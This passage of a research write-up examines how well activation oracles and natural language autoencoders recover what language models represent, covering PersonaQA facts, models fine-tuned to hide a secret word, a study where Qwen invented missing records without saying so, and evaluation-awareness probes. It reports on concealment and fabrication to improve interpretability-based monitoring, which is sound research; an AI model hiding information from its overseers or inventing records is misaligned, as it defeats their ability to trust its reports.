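An oracle could plausibly score slightly higher than the target on yes/no questions without reading any more facts than it did on the open questions. If it could read 14% of the facts and guessed on the rest, it would get about 57% of yes/no questions right. The oracles had also trained on about 336,000 yes/no questions about other subjects. The targets' results are more surprising, because the targets could state most of the facts but did little better than chance when asked to confirm them.

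### Facts missing at the name

The target answered questions that named an attribute, but the oracles received activations from "My name is Maria Silva", so neither the 80% nor the 55% applies to the prompt the oracles read. That prompt doesn't require the model to retrieve her favorite board game. The model could have the fact in its weights and recall it reliably when asked, but still not compute it on this prompt.

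The PersonaQA target models learned their facts from fine-tuning that modified every layer, so some facts might enter the computation only in later layers or at later tokens. Geva and colleagues described early retrieval at the end of a subject's name, which would make this less likely, but they studied facts from original training.

On PersonaQA, Karvonen and colleagues found that the oracles did better with activations from the whole prompt than from only the last token of the name. This may be because the facts are spread over several tokens, or simply because oracles work better with more input. The second explanation fits Bauer and colleagues' finding that invented answers became steadily rarer as they supplied activations from more positions.

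The 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5 shows that a good share of the facts could be read from a prompt containing only a name. The evidence for the open models is much weaker.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The cause of the yes/no results is easier to test. For each person, a researcher could compare the target's probability of "Yes" for the true sport with its probability for several false ones. If the true sport usually ranks first, the target has the fact and the 55% reflects a bias. If it doesn't, the researcher could let the target name the sport before judging the statement. A large improvement would show that the target had trouble retrieving and checking the fact in one step.

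Neither test would show whether the fact was present at the name. For that, the researcher could move activations between the fine-tuned target and the original model, which has never learned anything about Maria Silva. Both models would read the same prompt, "My name is Maria Silva. My favorite sport is", and the researcher would do two things at the layer that the oracle reads:

1. Copy the target's activations at the name into the original model. If the original model then writes "hockey", those activations contained the fact.
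2. Copy the original model's activations at the name into the target. If the target still writes "hockey", it can retrieve the fact after that layer, from its own weights.

If the first transfer fails and the second leaves the answer unchanged, the fact was probably not yet present at the name. If the first fails but the second destroys the answer, the target's activations carried something necessary that the original model couldn't use, and an oracle made from the original model might be unable to use it either.

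The researcher would repeat this for every fact that the target states correctly, then score the oracle only on the facts that survived the first transfer. Suppose the target states 480 of 600 facts correctly and the oracle reports 84 of them, which is the 17.5% from before. If 100 facts transfer and the oracle reports 75 of those, most of the apparent gap comes from facts that were missing or unusable at the name. If 400 transfer and the oracle reports 80 of those, the oracle itself misses 80% of the transferred facts, and the target's poor performance on yes/no questions does not explain those misses.

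## How other reader evaluations establish what the model represents

PersonaQA's answer key records what a target model can say when someone asks about a person, but the readers receive activations from a prompt that asks nothing. Other evaluations get their answer keys from the target's training, from records about a text, or from a second run of the model under different conditions. This avoids some of the problems with correct answers, but each key needs its own assumption about the activations:

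| What the reader should report | Source of the answer key | Assumption about the activations |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word | The researchers chose the word before training | They contain the word, not just clues to it |
| Whether a hint caused an error | A second run without the hint | They already reflect the hint's effect on the answer |
| An author's age, period or native language | Records about the document | The model has inferred the attribute |
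| That the model invented a record | A task that nobody could complete honestly | The model represents the record as invented |
| A mathematical technique | A judge's view of what is plausible | The model used that technique |
| The answer a model would give if interrupted | The model's output when interrupted | The model has settled on it by the tokens the reader receives |

### Secret words

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) introduced the secret-word models that many later evaluations use. The 20 models are copies of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned on conversations full of hints about one common noun. The word never appears in the training data or the prompts, so the model has to infer it from the hints.

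Another language model read the copies' hints to check that the copies had learned their words. It named the word from 54.5% of the responses, and for 95% of the copies it named the word from at least one response out of ten.

Good hints show that a copy is using something it learned about the word, but it may not represent the word itself. After several passes over hints about "smile", it could have memorized descriptions of happy faces. An oracle could then read those descriptions from the activations and infer "smile", just as the guessing model did. Torrielli and colleagues rightly point out that a correct answer can come only from the activations, because the text never contains the word, but the activations may have held only clues to it.

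When the researchers started a copy's reply with a phrase like "My secret word is", it finished with the right word 57.5% of the time after three rounds of the game, but only 2% of the time before any hints. The copy may have worked out the word from its own hints. The logit lens gives better evidence because it uses the model's own output layer to turn a middle-layer activation into word probabilities, so no second model can fill in the answer. The secret word ranked first for 16.5% of responses and in the top five for 35%. It was probably present more often, because the logit lens can miss information that is not yet in a form close to the model's output.

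How researchers plant a secret probably affects how easily it can be read. Karvonen and colleagues tested models whose fine-tuning data was 90% ordinary chat, to avoid making the secret unusually readable. Their oracle named the word 21% of the time. The 94% in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* came from models fine-tuned on the game alone. The two tests also used different target models, words and prompts, so the training data may not explain the whole difference. But a reader that finds a secret planted by narrow fine-tuning may do much worse on a fact the model learned from ordinary text.

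The word can also be present in the model's activations when the model isn't using it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of a secret-word model and had an autoencoder describe the difference. They recovered the word for most of the models, and the most informative tokens came before the user's message. Activations at those tokens are the same whatever the user asks, so the word was readable before the model had to give a hint.

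Karvonen and colleagues also test models with two other kinds of secret. In one, the model has learned the user's gender, which a reader could guess correctly half the time. In the other, the prompt contains coded instructions that the model follows without mentioning. A reader that recovered the code from the activations might decode it itself, so this test needs a text-only baseline that is given the coded prompt.

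### Separating behavior, activations and reader output

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* measures separately whether a model's replies leak its secret word, whether simpler tools can find the word in the activations, and whether an oracle names it. In one condition, the researchers supplied the model's reply, using neutral phrases such as "I understand," so that it contained no clues. Linear probes still identified the secret word every time, and did so more than 98% of the time on unrelated prompts, such as arithmetic questions.

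These probes are weaker evidence than their accuracy suggests. The researchers trained and tested them on activations from the same fine-tuned models and acknowledge that the probes could therefore have learned to recognize each model by some other side effect of its training. The same problem affects their probes inside the oracle, which usually identified the word a target was hiding even when the oracle did not name it.

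Comparing oracles on the same targets is more convincing. The oracle trained on the ordinary model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on models with the same secret. The researchers also trained a target to hide both "leaf" and "moon". From its activations, the oracle trained on the leaf model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while the oracle trained on the moon model did the reverse. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in some middle layers partly restored the missing word.

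Using one reader to grade another is usually circular. It isn't here, because the researchers chose the word themselves, and an oracle that recovers arbitrary words from many targets can't be relying on its own general knowledge.

### Rerunning the model without a hint

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an autoencoder's descriptions can reveal why a model made a mistake. They gave Qwen3-8B a prompt with 31 MMLU questions. A black square marked the correct option for the first 30 questions and a wrong option for the last. They asked for the answer to the last question five times with the misleading mark and five times without it.

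The researchers labeled an error as influenced by the hint if Qwen chose the marked option with the hint but answered correctly without it, and as not influenced if Qwen gave the same wrong answer either way. They dropped questions without a consistent answer in at least four of five attempts and kept 438 of each kind, matched for difficulty.

Lucky guesses do little harm to this key, because even if Qwen only guessed the correct answer when the hint was absent, the hint still changed what it wrote. A model that guessed anew each time would also seldom pass the consistency rule, since choosing at random from four options gives the same answer at least four times out of five only 6% of the time.

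But the label describes a difference between two runs, while the autoencoder receives a single activation from one run, taken at the misleading mark. Qwen may have encoded the mark at that point and only later begun to favor the marked option. If so, a description that omits the hint's influence is accurate but counts as a miss under the key.

The results give some support to this possibility. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of the changes to the autoencoder's recipe helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. They cite a later experiment by Karvonen and others, in which several activation readers were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether editing the prompt would change a model's behavior.

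### Attributes the model cannot report

Bazzani and Mossing took the labels for their tests of author age, historical period and native language from existing collections of blog posts, books and student essays. They removed documents that revealed the answer, then asked Qwen3-8B about each attribute in 32 phrasings to confirm that it could not reliably report the attribute from the text.

This answer key contains no behavioral labels, so luck and elimination cannot affect it. However, there is no evidence that Qwen inferred the attribute from any particular document. If an essay's author is Thai and the description doesn't mention it, Qwen may not have inferred it. The test can compare readers, but it cannot measure what share of Qwen's inferences a reader misses.

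A correct report is more informative, provided the target made the inference. Claude Opus 4.8 scores the descriptions, and it is much better than Qwen at inferring these attributes from text. If a description repeats a writer's grammatical mistakes, Opus could infer the writer's native language from them itself. The 32 phrasings partly address this, because Qwen itself did better when reading the descriptions than when reading the documents. Giving the judge short excerpts from the documents instead of descriptions would be a useful further control.

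The strength of Opus also limits where researchers can use the test. The test is meant to find hidden knowledge, so if a stronger model readily reports an author's native language, researchers would need to choose new attributes for it.

Bazzani and Mossing built another key from 62 clerical tasks that were impossible to complete, for example because a tool was broken. They kept cases where Qwen reliably invented the missing information without saying so, and checked whether the descriptions showed signs of the invention, such as "mock license records". We can be certain from the label that Qwen invented the information, but not whether it represented the information as invented, because a model can write a false record while treating it like any other record.

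In this evaluation, the judge found signs of invention in about 1% of descriptions from transcripts where Qwen hadn't invented anything. This false-positive rate is close to a measurement of $f$, the hit rate on unrepresented facts, which few reader evaluations provide. However, it could underestimate $f$ for the invented records, because a reader that recovered the failed request from the activations could infer the invention from that request.

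### Plausible mathematical techniques

Bazzani and Mossing also had Qwen answer 4,913 competition problems from MATH without writing any reasoning. They took the activation just before the answer and sampled five descriptions of it. A judge saw each description separately, along with the problem, Qwen's answer and the correct answer. Qwen passed if at least one description mentioned a plausible way to solve the problem, such as a formula for the roots of an equation.

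A plausible technique may not be the one Qwen used. The autoencoder might recover the problem's topic from the activation and name a standard method for it. Qwen might have used a different method, made an educated guess from the size of the numbers, or recited the answer. Recitation is a real possibility because an earlier Qwen model had memorized many MATH problems.

Allowing five attempts makes accidental matches more likely. If each description had an independent 20% chance of naming a plausible technique by accident, 67% of the problems would pass.

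To test whether Qwen used the technique, a researcher would have to change the activation so that the description names another method, and see whether the answer changes in the way expected from that method. An easier control is to give the judge the description from a different problem on the same topic. If that description passes nearly as often as the original, the score mostly reflects the topic.

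In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) use a similar comparison for claims about a text. For example, they compare the description of "Alice lent Bob a book" with that of "Bob lent Alice a book". They give no credit for a description that says only that someone lent a book.

### What a judge can check

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes truths about the input text from truths that the activation itself determines and truths about the model's whole process, such as what it plans. A judge without access to the model's hidden knowledge can check only the claims about the text.

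Lek and colleagues checked such claims for four published autoencoders and found that the text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of them. However, another model could use the same descriptions to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The descriptions evidently carry a lot of information along with many false details.

A claim that the text does not support may still be true of the activation. For example, a recipe that has not mentioned butter may lead the target model to predict that it will. Lek and colleagues note that their check measures support from the text and does not test how well a description captures the model's computation.

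Denamganaï changed one claim in each description to make it false, then used the autoencoder's reconstructor to test which version better matched the activation. The original matched better 60.2% of the time in 35 comparisons, which is compatible with chance. When the alternatives described other activations, the original matched better in all 320 comparisons. The experiment assumes that the original descriptions are true, which the results of Lek and colleagues make doubtful. If a description already contains several false claims, adding another may make little difference. Even so, a description can identify its activation very well without being reliable on any particular detail.

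### Why a description may omit something

Bazzani and Mossing give three explanations for missing information. Hint influence and author age may be absent from the activations, and the reader may not have fully learned to report secret words. The third explanation, that training did not reward the information, fits historical period and mathematical technique. Scores for both rose early in training and then fell, although the autoencoder kept getting better at rebuilding activations. Details that helped more with rebuilding may have replaced this information. For historical period, the decline is good evidence that the later omissions come from the reader rather than the activations, because an earlier version of it reported the information from the same kind of activation. The decline for mathematical technique is harder to interpret, because the later descriptions may only have contained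 fewer plausible guesses.

### Yes/no scores in AObench

AObench, the test suite that Bauer and colleagues released, contains tasks with several kinds of answer key. In one task, an oracle predicts which option a model would choose on an MMLU question if someone interrupted its reasoning. The model's output is the right key for this task even if it is a lucky guess, because the oracle is predicting the model's output, not its knowledge.

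On the yes/no task about flattery, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, but its AUC was 0.83. This means it scored a true case above a false one 83% of the time. Bauer and colleagues recommend AUC for yes/no tasks because it is unaffected by an oracle's overall tendency to answer "No" and varies less with the wording of the question. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) also uses AUC and reports a mean of 0.85 over five kinds of behavior.

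A good AUC doesn't tell a user which answers to believe, because the user still has to choose a cutoff. It also suffers from bad labels. Suppose a share $g$ of the cases labeled "true" are really like the false ones, and the reader scores them accordingly. Then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-g)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} + 0.5g$$

With $g = 0.3$, a reader with a true AUC of 0.90 would appear to score only 0.78.

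The order of the options can also bias an oracle. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in "evaluation or deployment", then swapping the two words and averaging the results. This cancels any preference for the option listed last.

Early in their project, Bauer and colleagues also trained a text-only baseline, a model that received all the preceding text instead of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle. They were too unsure of this result to treat it as strong evidence, but it is a reason to run the baseline before attributing an oracle's score to the activations.

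### Confidence and agreement

A researcher can ask an oracle the same question several times and keep an answer only when the samples agree. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues found that an oracle was right 46.6% of the time without filtering. When they required at least eight of ten samples to agree, they kept 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those answers were correct.

The filter makes individual answers much more trustworthy but widens the reader gap. It removes more than half of the oracle's correct answers, so the oracle now fails to report about 82% of the words instead of 53%. Researchers should therefore report both precision and the share of items kept.

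Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence on 6,000 samples for each of four oracles. The table shows accuracy when the oracle wrote freely and when it scored the 20 possible words, followed by the AUC of three confidence measures at separating right answers from wrong ones:

| Target model | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, 20 words | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, agreement of samples | AUC, word scores |
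|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" almost every time. Agreement among 20 samples worked much better, and five labeled secret words were enough to tune it so that the agreement rate roughly matched the chance of being right.

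Scoring the possible words also changes the measured gap. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B appears to miss 78% of the secret words when it answers in free text and 41% when it has a list of 20 possible words, although the activations are the same. Guessing from the list would explain only about 5 percentage points of its accuracy. Even when none of the 20 free-text answers contained the secret word, scoring the list found it about a quarter of the time.

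These confidence measures may not work for ordinary facts. An oracle is unlikely to keep giving the right secret word unless the activations indicate it, so agreement across samples suggests that it has read something from them. But an oracle asked about Astrid Lindgren could answer "Sweden" in all 20 samples because it learned her birthplace in its own training or guessed it from her name. Researchers should therefore check an oracle's confidence on invented people with Swedish-sounding names before relying on it for real people.

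### A procedure for evaluating a reader

The following procedure is for facts that a target model learned in ordinary training, where researchers have to start from its correct answers.

1. Choose the layer, tokens and grading rule in advance. A key for birthplaces at the last token of a name is a different key from one at the last token of the prompt, where a reader may only detect the next word.
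2. Screen the labels. Ask each question without options and in several wordings, check whether the name or prompt gives the answer away, and ask separately for a related fact that would be hard to guess, such as the town of birth. Keep the weaker items but give them a lower grade.
3. Test some of the facts with interventions. If moving an activation into another prompt carries the specific fact with it, and the activation of an invented person with a similar name doesn't have the same effect, give the fact the highest grade.
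4. Add invented subjects whose names contain the same cues as the real ones. Run them through the same reader and grader to estimate $f$, separately for each grade if the cues differ.
5. Add text-only controls. Give a copy of the reader the prompt without the activations, and train it on the same task if the reader had such training. Also give the reader activations from identical words that follow different contexts, as one AObench task does. If its answers never change, it is probably relying on the words.
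6. Record the reader's free answer, its scores for a list of candidates with the order varied, and its agreement over repeated samples. This helps separate facts the reader can't find from facts it finds but doesn't write.
7. Report the hit rate for each grade of evidence as well as the total.
8. Give a range for the gap, using the correction formula with the lowest and highest defensible values of $g$ and $f$.

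Suppose a researcher grades 1,000 correct answers this way:

| Evidence that the fact is represented | Facts | Reader's matches | Plausible number represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intervention moved the fact | 200 | 160 | 200 |
| Passed the behavioral tests, including the related fact | 400 | 260 | 300 to 400 |
| Correct, but a cue could explain it | 400 | 120 | 120 to 250 |

The reader matches 540 answers, so the apparent gap is 46%. Between 620 and 850 of the facts are represented, so $g$ is between 0.15 and 0.38. If $f$, estimated from the invented subjects, is between 0.05 and 0.10, the corrected gap is between 16% and 38%.

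A researcher could reasonably say that the gap is probably in the upper part of this range. A gap of 16%, the lower end, would require the reader to report 88% of the represented facts in the weakest group but only 80% of those in the strongest, even though facts with weaker evidence are probably harder to read. Testing more of the weakest group with interventions could narrow the range.
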